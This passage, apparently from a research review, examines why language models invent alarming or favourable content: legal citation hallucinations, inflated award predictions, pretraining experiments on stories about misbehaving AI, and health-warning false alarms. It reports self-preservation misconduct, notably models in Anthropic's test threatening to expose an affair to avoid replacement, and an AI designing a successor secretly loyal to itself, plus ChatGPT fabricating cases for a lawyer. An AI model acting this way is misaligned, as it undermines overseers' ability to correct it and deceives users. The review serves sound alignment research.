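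| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which court decided this case? | 0% | 49.1% | 83.1% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 79.9% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Name a case that the opinion cites | 82.8% | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| What is the case's citation? | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |

Across all the checkable questions, the models did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts. Part of that gap comes from the number of possible answers rather than the courts' fame. The prompt included a citation that revealed the level of the court, which left one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the appeals courts and 94 for the district courts. GPT-4's errors on citations showed the opposite pattern.

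The comparison within the Supreme Court is cleaner. Dahl and colleagues ranked its cases by how central they are in the citation network, and for three of the four models, errors fell sharply among roughly the top tenth. But of all the appeals courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

These results show where models make mistakes, and the question about authorship also shows which wrong answers they give. Llama 2 named Justice Joseph Story far too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with Justice John McLean. Story was an influential judge, but McLean is better known for his dissents than for the majority opinions the question asked about. Dahl and colleagues had the models give their single most likely answer, which can exaggerate a small skew, so the training text may overrepresent both men much less than the answers did.

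The lean toward famous judges doesn't support the hypothesis about alarm, because a famous judge is no more alarming than an obscure one. It does fit a model that falls back on familiar names. When asked what happened after a Supreme Court decision, GPT-4 tended to give the uneventful answer that the litigation ended there, although the Court sends many cases back to a lower court for further proceedings.

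The models could also be led into inventing conflict. Dahl and colleagues asked about dissents by judges who hadn't dissented, and GPT-4 accepted the false premise for 69% of the Supreme Court cases and 84% of the appeals court cases. When they asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision it had never overruled, GPT-4 accepted the premise 53% of the time and PaLM 2 every time. Llama 2 did so only 3% of the time, but it often rejected true premises as well.

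### Newer models and research tools

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that were invented, or that attached the wrong name to a real reference, fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for the late-2025 GPT-5.1.

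The lean toward famous cases shrank over the same period. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations from other cases, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. Less famous cases may suit an argument better, but they take longer to check.

Legal research tools that search a database before answering make fewer errors, but a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), still put their error rate at 17% to 33%. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. An answer can also cite a real source and still be wrong. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the test should be whether the cited source supports the claim, given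 its date, court and jurisdiction.

AI can help check citations, but it raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 search legal databases for errors in 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real briefs into which the researchers had inserted mistakes. It caught 84.4% of the errors. Its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 55.0%, which implies that nearly 60% of its warnings were about citations the researchers had counted as sound. Outside that test, the researchers' system found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers had filed with state supreme courts before language models were in use.

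### An overbooked flight from Bangkok

The best-known invented case comes from a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Roberto Mata sued because a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the deadline, so he asked ChatGPT to make that argument, then to provide supporting cases, and then to provide more.

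One result was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court. Judge P. Kevin Castel described its flaws in his June 2023 ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*. The invented opinion names three real judges, one of whom sits on a different appeals court. It begins with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turns to Anish Varghese, who couldn't board an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. He files for one kind of bankruptcy but is later said to be in another, while the airline goes bankrupt in China. The opinion relies on at least six cases that don't exist as cited, and it breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish" and imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm.

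The invented *Varghese* opinion mentions a death but almost immediately turns to a lost seat on a plane, so it is weak evidence of a lean toward drama. Another invented case, *Miller v. United Airlines*, concerns a real crash from 1991, but crashes are common in published aviation law, so the training text could explain that choice. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern either way.

The influence of the request is much clearer. Schwartz had asked for cases about bankrupt airlines, and as Castel put it, "the chatbot complied by making them up". In *Miller*, United files for bankruptcy in December 1992, but Castel found no public record of any such filing around that time. Nearly all of the real decisions in the brief also failed to support the points Schwartz cited them for.

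The same thing happens with defendants. In a Pennsylvania lawsuit that Liu and colleagues describe, the defendant's lawyer cited a real decision as emphasising that a plaintiff must prove the exact defamatory words someone used. The decision contains no such statement, but the claim favoured the defendant.

Court filings can't show how often chatbots invent cases that favour the user, because lawyers have no reason to file one that hurts their client. A fairer test would be to ask a model for cases on each side of a made-up legal question, and then ask neutrally what courts have decided. If it invented equally good support for both sides, the request would explain which side the invented cases favour. People without lawyers may be especially exposed to invented support, since they are more likely to start from a mistaken idea of the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) says a model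 is likely to accept such an idea and build its answer on it.

### How many filings contain inventions

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material in legal filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most involve people representing themselves.

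*Commit or Abstain?* describes the number of cases as still growing, with 1,264 of the 2,203 then listed coming from 2026. The total is growing, but the quarterly count has fallen during the year, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

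Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. A wholly fictitious case is easier to spot than a real one with a slightly distorted holding, so the database probably misses many subtler errors.

### Predicted awards and sentences

Testing whether models overstate legal outcomes requires comparing their predictions with court decisions. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for money awarded by the European Court of Human Rights. When the Court finds a violation, it can compensate the victim for suffering and other intangible harm, and no formula sets the amount. The models received the facts and the rights violated in 2,897 recent cases, but not the sums the applicants claimed or the Court's reasoning about compensation.

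The real awards averaged €11,713, so a program that always guessed zero would be off by that amount on average. GPT-5.4, when asked simply for a figure, was off by an average of €25,438. Underestimates can account for at most €11,713 of this, because no guess can fall short by more than the award itself. Overestimates must therefore account for at least €13,725, so GPT-5.4's predictions were too high by at least €2,012 on average.

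This is the best evidence that a model overstates legal awards, but the details suggest that dramatic training text is not the cause. Some of the largest errors came from multiplying an award by the number of applicants. In a case with 195 applicants, Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €1.5 million, as if each applicant would receive a separate award, but the Court awarded €7,500 in total. GPT-5.4's average error fell to €16,266 when it was prompted to reason in steps and not to multiply by the number of applicants. With an average error that small, the same calculation no longer shows whether its guesses were too high or too low overall.

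Models also predicted awards for applicants who received nothing. The Court awarded no money in 32.9% of the test cases, but an agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 predicted an average of €21,977 for them. When the Court awards nothing, it is usually because it considers the finding of a violation sufficient or because the applicant never asked for money. The models had no access to this information. Even CatBoost, a statistical program trained on thousands of the Court's past awards, predicted an average of €3,089 in these cases. When Pu and colleagues gave the MiniMax agent the applicants' claims and the Court's reasoning, it identified nearly all of the zero awards.

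*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) asked three models which side should have won real appeals. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed with the court slightly more than half the time, and Gemini 1.5 agreed less often. These rates don't show whether the models favoured plaintiffs or defendants.

Studies of criminal sentences mostly don't test whether models lean toward dramatic answers. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) examined whether case details, which it calls labels, change the sentences that models give in Chinese cases. For one model, GLM-4, nine of 25 labels had a statistically significant effect on sentence length, when chance alone would produce two or three. This is evidence that the model is inconsistent, but its sentences could still be too light on average. *Agents on the Bench* (2024) predicted prison terms for 500 cases from a Chinese benchmark that excludes death and life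 sentences, which a model biased toward drama would be most likely to overuse.

The predictions about trials and harsh sentences therefore remain untested. Lera and colleagues' data would allow a good test for civil cases. Lera and colleagues forecast outcomes with a statistical model and used a language model only to extract information from the documents. But a researcher could show a chatbot the opening complaint in each case and ask how the dispute will end. If the chatbot predicted far fewer settlements and far more trials than the record contains, its errors would match the bias in published decisions.

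## Experiments that change the training

A chatbot's predictions could match the bias in published court decisions for reasons other than its training text. A stronger test is to change the training text, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes. The largest experiments of this kind concern text about AI systems that deceive people or resist control. Fiction and commentary supply far more cases of such behavior than real life does.

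### Stories about dangerous AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents that matched a list of AI-related terms, 9.3% of the main corpus. The other two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, written in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

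The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 invented scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the people in charge would want. For example, an AI designing its successor could make the successor secretly loyal to it. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of scenarios but not the second.

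| Text about AI | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence that existing text about AI makes models behave worse. It doesn't show that the frightening stories are responsible, because the list also removed neutral and favourable text about AI.

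Adding more documents about misbehaviour had a surprisingly small effect, and none on the scenarios that the documents didn't cover. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, but they often described an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, and there were about 2,800 of them for each scenario in the first group. Training on them was close to giving the model the answers, although the improvement also extended to the other scenarios.

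All four models then went through the same post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in the first group, and the model trained on text about good behaviour chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

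*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal with offensive language. The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, raising the forum's share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 points. Base models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output. But when the researchers adjusted the models' internal numbers to discourage toxicity, the models trained on more 4chan text became less toxic than the others, up to a point. Their explanation is that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress.

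So a base model's output can follow its training data while the finished model shows the opposite tendency. If the same is true of severe illness, a chatbot trained on many case reports might be easier to correct than one trained on few.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested whether the effect of AI stories survives in a more capable model. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained separate copies on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good or bad stories. They then trained both copies, and a third that had been trained on neither set of stories, to reason about mathematics and code. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad stories mostly scored alike, and both did as well as or better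 than the third copy. When the models worked as agents, the three showed no clear difference.

A small amount of later training can also override a much larger amount of earlier training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a shipping business in which a dispatcher can either follow a charter of rules or hire the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter also meant hiring the cheapest crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, it followed the charter 13% of the time.

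In conversation, though, the second model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as the first. A model's choices can evidently change while its stated views stay the same. By analogy, a chatbot might correctly state how rare brain bleeds are and still put one in an invented scan report, so researchers need to test both what it states and what it invents.

### The blackmail emails

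Anthropic has blamed stories about AI for a well-known failure of its models. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 had access to the email of a fictional company. It learned from the messages that another model was about to replace it and that the employee responsible was having an affair. In up to 96% of runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. According to Bölling's *Anthropic finds answer*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same in 95% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

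Anthropic later said it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Palat, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains this belief. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with no examples of an AI using tools such as email. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues suggest that in a situation so unlike its safety training, the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI usually go.

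Some of their evidence supports this. When the researchers ran a smaller version of the post-training, misconduct fell slightly, so the post-training probably didn't cause it. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on fiction about well-behaved AI reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a large set of such stories, combined with documents about the written principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

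Kutasov and colleagues added good stories but did not remove the bad ones. Training on 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas also reduced the average rate of misconduct in three scenarios, from 22% to about 1%. If such different texts can both lower the rate, the success of the good stories is weak evidence that bad stories caused the misconduct. Tice and colleagues did remove text about AI from the training data, but their models were much smaller.

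The test scenario was also dramatic. The inbox contained emails about both an affair and an imminent shutdown, and Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team saying that the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people". A scenario written for that purpose can't show how often a model adds drama on its own.

These experiments on AI stories mostly measure how models act in invented scenarios. A model that writes a blackmail email in one of them is not making a claim about how often AI systems blackmail people. OpenAI also used some real ChatGPT conversations and included factual errors in one of its checks, and Kutasov and colleagues tested for hallucination, but neither reported whether the false claims were alarming. The results may still be relevant to invented answers, because when later training offers little guidance, a model may fall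 back on what its earlier training text suggests, whether it is choosing an action or inventing a scan result. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation is also closer to the idea that a model continues the story it is given than to the idea that it reproduces the proportions of its training data.

### Raters prefer typical text

Post-training on human ratings could pull invented answers toward the ordinary. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tend to favour familiar, predictable text. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had been rated equally correct. Raters tended to score the answer that was more probable under a base model as more helpful, and this held for two different base models.

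They describe a rater's score roughly as

score = real quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

where α measures the taste for typical text. It came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, and zero would have meant no such taste. Training then rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with a strength called β. The best compromise between the two is

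new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × e^(quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Since α is positive, γ is greater than 1. When several answers are equally good, the quality term cancels, and raising the probabilities to the power γ shifts probability from the less likely answers to the more likely ones.

The rare condition had 33% of the write-ups, against 67% for the common one. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, and the rare condition's share falls to 0.33² / (0.33² + 0.67²), or about 20%. The preference for typical text thus removes part of the skew, and a larger γ would remove more.

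However, "typical" here means typical of the base model's text, not necessarily of the world. If the alarming answer started at 60%, the same calculation would raise it to 69%. If the murders invented about Holmen were typical of text about obscure Norwegians, raters' preference for typical text would make such inventions more common.

*Verbalized Sampling* also suggests a way to see past this effect. A model that keeps giving the same answer will produce a wider range if the user asks for five answers with their probabilities. In creative writing, this recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Researchers could likewise ask for five possible scan results to check whether the model produces any besides the bleed.

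Post-training doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can leave a model's output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. This may partly explain why Perez and colleagues found so little difference in tone between base and post-trained models in their telephone game.

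### Safety training and warnings

Raters may also reward caution, which the formula counts as quality. In the example above, raters' taste for typical text reduced the odds of the rare condition from about 1 to 2 to about 1 to 4. If raters also liked answers that mention the serious possibility, the quality term would raise the odds again. A factor of 2 would return the rare condition's share to about 33%, and a factor of 4 would raise it to nearly 50%, well above its share of the text. Post-training could therefore make answers calmer or more alarming than the base model's, depending on which preference is stronger.

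The evidence that safety training adds warnings is mostly indirect. ChatGPT Health's tendency to send people with sore throats to a doctor looks like learned caution, but nobody compared it with a base model. Kang and colleagues come closer to showing how such a tendency could form. They trained a model on trivia questions, replacing the correct answer with "I don't know" for questions it couldn't answer correctly. The model then gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. In a control, they spread the same number of "I don't know" labels over all the questions, and the model's use of the phrase no longer depended on whether it could answer correctly.

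Both versions had the same number of cautious examples, so the difference in results came from which questions those examples were attached to. If developers attach "see a doctor today" mainly to medical questions that a model can't answer, the model may learn to give that advice whenever it is unsure. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment used trivia and contained no medical warnings.

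Safety training might add many warnings without changing which scan results a model makes up, because a warning isn't an invented fact. The preference for typical text could also make the made-up results less dramatic, so a chatbot might invent a normal scan and still recommend going to hospital. Studies that score only the overall tone of an answer can't separate these two effects.

### Inventions that read like stories

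Inventions may also become dramatic because models fill gaps with stories. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, found that invented answers were more story-like than accurate ones. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or non-stories, then used it to score texts in three collections of dialogue. Each score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the text is a story.

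| Collection | Who wrote the answers | Invented | Accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT (invented answers) | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The largest gap comes from answers that people wrote, so it isn't evidence of how language models invent answers. For ChatGPT the gap is only 0.017, about a tenth of the usual variation between answers. This gap reverses at the upper end, where a quarter of the accurate answers scored above 0.768 and a quarter of the invented ones above 0.759.

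Part of the gap in FaithDial may also exist because the accurate group included replies labelled "generic" or "uncooperative", which contain no invention and hardly any story. An anecdote told in answer to a question about trains will score higher than a reply that avoids the question, whether or not the anecdote is true.

The classifier measures how story-like an answer is, not how alarming it is. It could give a high score to a made-up account of a picnic that has characters and a sequence of events, and a low score to a false statement that 40% of headaches are due to tumours, because nothing happens in it. Sui and colleagues present story-likeness as a possible benefit, since people use stories to make sense of incomplete information. To connect their result with the hypothesis, researchers would have to sort the invented answers by how severe or threatening they are, then check whether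 the more story-like ones are also more alarming at the same level of detail.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would vary the share of severe cases in a training corpus and count the severe cases that the resulting models invent. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Kang and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment changed only a late stage of training. Li and colleagues varied the pretraining text but measured offensive language.

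In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of made-up people, each with a birthplace, a university, an employer and a few other details. The models first learned how common each value was in the whole population, such as what share of people came from Shanghai. They learned which details belonged to whom only after a plateau, which lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. During the plateau, a model's best guess about anyone was the overall proportions, as the corpus hypothesis requires.

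But once the models began to learn about individuals, they also became overconfident about people they had never seen. Their guesses might then have stopped following the overall proportions, so an experiment should check the invented answers at several stages of training.

Researchers could adapt these biographies by adding a brain scan result to each. One corpus might give a severe result to 1% of patients, and others to 10%, 33% and 60%, with everything else the same. Researchers would then ask the model trained on each corpus about patients who weren't in the records, sampling answers in proportion to their probability, and count the severe results. If models just copy how often severe results appear in the corpus, the share of severe results among their invented answers should match the share in the training text.

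A second set of corpora could keep the skewed records and add textbook sentences stating that only 1% of scans find anything severe. If the models then invented severe findings less often, that would show a model can use a general statement to correct a biased sample of cases. The researchers could then give all the models the same post-training. If post-training rewards typical text, severe findings should become rarer in models where they made up less than half of the inventions and more common where they made up more than half. They would become more common in all the models if it rewards caution.

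Researchers who change a model's training to test this would have to read its output as well as count the invented answers. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), giving a model more training text of the same type seemed to cut its rate of invented figures by 17.9 percentage points, but only because the model repeated one sentence until it had no room left for figures of any kind.

The experiment would need relatively little compute. Each of Li and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a dozen such runs would need at most about 2,300 chip-hours, while one of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000. The experiment would be worth repeating with models of several sizes, because the proportions in text influenced larger models' answers about the colour of bananas less than they influenced small models' answers.

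## What false alarms do to the people who receive them

Researchers began measuring the effects of alarming health information well before chatbots, when people typed their symptoms into search engines. In *Cyberchondria* (2009), White and Horvitz of Microsoft counted how often web pages mentioned each of three common symptoms together with two harmless causes and one serious cause. They examined a 40-million-page sample of the web, the top ten results from a general search engine, and the top ten from a medical search service. The table shows the serious cause's share of mentions of the three causes. ALS is a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement.

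| Symptom and serious cause | Web sample | General search | Medical search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headache, brain tumour | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches, ALS | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain, heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

About 1 American in 10,000 develops a brain tumour in a given year, and headaches are very common, so White and Horvitz put the real chance that a headache means a tumour far below 3%. The web sample, which resembles a pretraining corpus more than the search results do, therefore overstated the danger, and the search engine's ranking raised the figure more than eightfold. If search engines still do this, the results might skew the answers of a chatbot that searches the web toward alarm more than its training does. White and Horvitz suspect a feedback loop, in which worried people click on pages about grave illnesses and the search engine then ranks those pages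 higher.

White and Horvitz also examined 11,158 search sessions in which someone had entered a common symptom. Using a program, they identified 5.3% of the sessions as moving on to a serious illness or more worrying wording, and 7.4% as moving on to a harmless explanation. The program missed many sessions of both kinds. After checking 250 of the remaining sessions by hand, they estimated that about a third of all sessions escalated and about a quarter moved to something harmless. Search logs can't show whether those people were frightened or just curious.

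Their survey of 515 Microsoft employees comes closer to measuring fear. Searching for health information had made 38% of them more anxious at some point, and 24% had made a doctor's appointment they probably wouldn't have made otherwise. Of those, 73% said the appointment showed that their worries were unjustified. Some of the other 27% may have had an illness that needed treatment, in which case the alarm was useful. Only a tenth of the invited employees took part, and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to respond. Big Think describes a later study of 5,000 people which suggested that looking up symptoms on Google does less harm than people commonly think.

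### What people do after asking a chatbot

*Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools* (2026) points out that a search engine offers several pages to compare, while a chatbot usually gives one coherent answer. A single answer could make a false alarm more convincing, but it could also spare the reader a page of frightening headlines.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 600 people in Germany. Each participant read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada, and chose again. The table shows how often they chose correctly.

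| Cases | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Before Ada | After Ada |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 54.8% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Self-care | 16.3% | 8.1% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| Emergency | 68.2% | 90.9% | 63.6% | 81.8% |

After reading ChatGPT's answer, 13% of people chose more urgent care than before and 4% chose less urgent care. With Ada, 11% chose more urgent care and 16% chose less. So on balance ChatGPT made people more cautious, and it halved the already small share who correctly decided to stay at home. It may also have helped people recognise emergencies, but too few participants saw an emergency to rule out chance.

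Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who used one of the two tools. One participant had been fairly sure the symptoms weren't urgent, but felt confused after ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Others decided to see a doctor quickly because there were so many possibilities. A list like that can alarm people even if every item on it is a real possible cause.

The Oxford experiment in which only 43% of chatbot users made the right decision suggests, by contrast, that chatbots don't generally frighten people. In the full report, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), people tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were, whether they used a chatbot or their usual sources. Those using their usual sources were also more likely than chatbot users to name a condition from the doctors' list of serious ones. The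 two experiments used different cases, and Kopka's participants read a finished answer while Bean's typed their own questions, often leaving out important symptoms. People may also behave differently when the symptoms are their own, as *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (The Star, 2026) notes.

Neither trial measured anxiety. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes the largest survey that did, which covered nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI about their health had 52% greater odds of screening positive for anxiety. But anxious people have more reason to ask about their health, and the survey can't separate that from any effect of the answers.

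Some people find the answers calming. Many patients in *More than Decision Support* (2026) said that clear explanations from a chatbot eased their anxiety. In a Polish survey, *Generative AI use before medical visits* (2026), people who trusted AI more reported a smaller increase in anxiety, although frightening answers may have made the others distrust it.

An average could hide opposite effects on different people. *Position* (2025), which argues that overly cautious health answers are dangerous, cites a 2016 finding that people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking their symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. The same person can also react both ways. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) is one person's three-year record of using ChatGPT during panic attacks. The explanations sometimes eased the fear and sometimes set off another round of checking, though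 in one episode ChatGPT tried to interrupt the repeated blood pressure measurements. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* concludes that there is no direct evidence yet that generative AI causes this kind of anxiety, which seems right to me.

### Believable posts and exaggerated ones

Exaggerating frightening content may not make it more misleading. In *Mining Evidence about Your Symptoms* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 104 people with no diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) read five social media posts and then rated their own symptoms. Average inattention scores, out of 36, were 13.4 among those who read about unrelated conditions, 18.3 among those who read realistic posts about ADHD, and 15.8 among those who read posts that exaggerated how severe or common ADHD is. Only the realistic posts produced a statistically significant rise.

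Participants often dismissed the exaggerated posts as sensational but recognised themselves in the realistic ones. The two ADHD groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that exaggeration reduces the effect. It does suggest that an invented "small bleed on the left side" could do more harm than a dramatic story, because the reader has less reason to doubt it.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect. Another 100 people rated their symptoms, read the realistic posts, and rated themselves again, using either a questionnaire or one of three chatbots. One chatbot only asked about symptoms, one also asked for specific examples, and one asked when the symptom did not occur. Inattention scores rose by 2.2 points with the questionnaire, 0.96 with the simple chatbot, 0.76 with the one that asked for examples, and 0.32 with the one that asked for counterexamples.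 The last two rises weren't statistically significant, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extra questions worked. But with 25 people in each group, the difference between 0.96 and 0.76 is weak evidence that asking for examples helped. The difference between the questionnaire and any of the chatbots was clearer.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Suppose 100,000 people tell a chatbot about the same symptom, and 10 of them have a dangerous illness. The chatbot warns all 10 to get help today, but it also warns 5% of the others. That makes 10 correct warnings and about 5,000 false ones, so about 1 warning in 500 is correct.

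The system is fairly accurate. It identifies everyone who has the illness and correctly reassures 95% of healthy people. A warning raises a person's chance of having the illness by a factor of 20, but because the illness is so rare, that is an increase from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1 in 500. For even half of the warnings to be right, the chatbot could wrongly alarm only about 1 healthy person in 10,000.

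Whether 5,000 false alarms are worth it depends on what each error costs. If a warning prevents the harm of a miss, the warnings do more good than harm when

10 × harm of a miss > 5,000 × harm of a false alarm

which means that a miss has to be more than 500 times as bad as a false alarm. When the miss could be fatal and the false alarm wastes an afternoon, that is easy to accept. Suppose that each false alarm costs $200 and that the warnings save five of the 10 lives. The total cost is $1 million, or $200,000 per life. US government agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so by that standard the warnings are a bargain.

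This result depends heavily on the assumptions, though. If the 5,000 false alarms each lead to a procedure that kills 1 patient in 1,000, they will cause about five deaths and cancel out the five lives saved. The benefit also shrinks if most of the 10 would have gone to hospital without the chatbot's advice. And 5,000 extra people in emergency departments can delay other patients' treatment. Kopka and colleagues found that people are inclined to see a doctor when in doubt, and are therefore more concerned about unnecessary demand on emergency services than about missed emergencies.

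People may also stop acting on warnings. Suppose that after enough false alarms only 40% of people act on one. The chatbot that detects all 10 cases then helps four people. A less sensitive chatbot that detects eight cases and wrongly alarms 0.5% of the others would be right about once in 60 warnings. If 90% of people acted on those warnings, it would help about seven. Hospital doctors override most warnings from prescribing software, but none of the chatbot studies above tested whether the public does the same. Many people already don't follow chatbots' advice. In a survey reported in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), 30 of the 63 people who had used chatbots for health information had followed the advice.

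User satisfaction won't necessarily reveal the problem, because someone who rushes to hospital and learns that nothing is wrong may well be grateful for the warning. Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful.

### When caution is no defence

The argument for accepting false alarms applies only if a warning is more likely when the danger is real. An invented scan result is no more likely when the person is ill. If a chatbot that had seen no scans told a random 5% of the 100,000 people that theirs showed something dangerous, it would frighten about 5,000 healthy people and alert, on average, only 0.5 of the 10 who were ill. It could have advised everyone with worrying symptoms to see a doctor without making up a result.

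Invented accusations are even harder to defend as caution. When someone asks a chatbot who a person is, leaving out a real conviction usually does little harm, while inventing one can make an innocent person lose a job. If a false accusation is 10 times as bad as failing to mention a true one, a chatbot should mention a crime only when it is at least 91% sure. A patient who goes to hospital unnecessarily at least gets an examination, but a wrongly accused person gets no benefit.

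In other fields, whether false alarms are worth accepting depends on how easily someone can check them. Nearly 60% of GPT-5's warnings about legal citations were false in the test described earlier, but a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, and missing an invented case can lead to a fine. A false alert about a school shooting frightens thousands of parents at once, but an accurate one could save lives, so it makes more sense to check the recording before sending an alert than to stop the alerts.

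### Telling people how likely the danger is

White and Horvitz proposed that search engines show how common a serious illness is and how common the harmless explanations are, but they didn't test this. *eHealth literacy in emergency care* (2026) reviews a study that found lower anxiety among people who either didn't search or used a version of Google that directed them to physician-approved information. That supports directing people to better sources, but it isn't evidence that showing base rates would help.

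Some of Kopka's interviewees liked that Ada gave figures such as "4 out of 100 people" beside a diagnosis, and one complained that ChatGPT gave none. Ada also did better than ChatGPT at persuading people to stay at home when they could. But the two differed in many other ways in the advice they gave, so the trial doesn't show that the numbers were the reason. Better evidence for using numbers instead of words comes from the statin patients who overestimated the risk of a "rare" side effect until they saw the figure.

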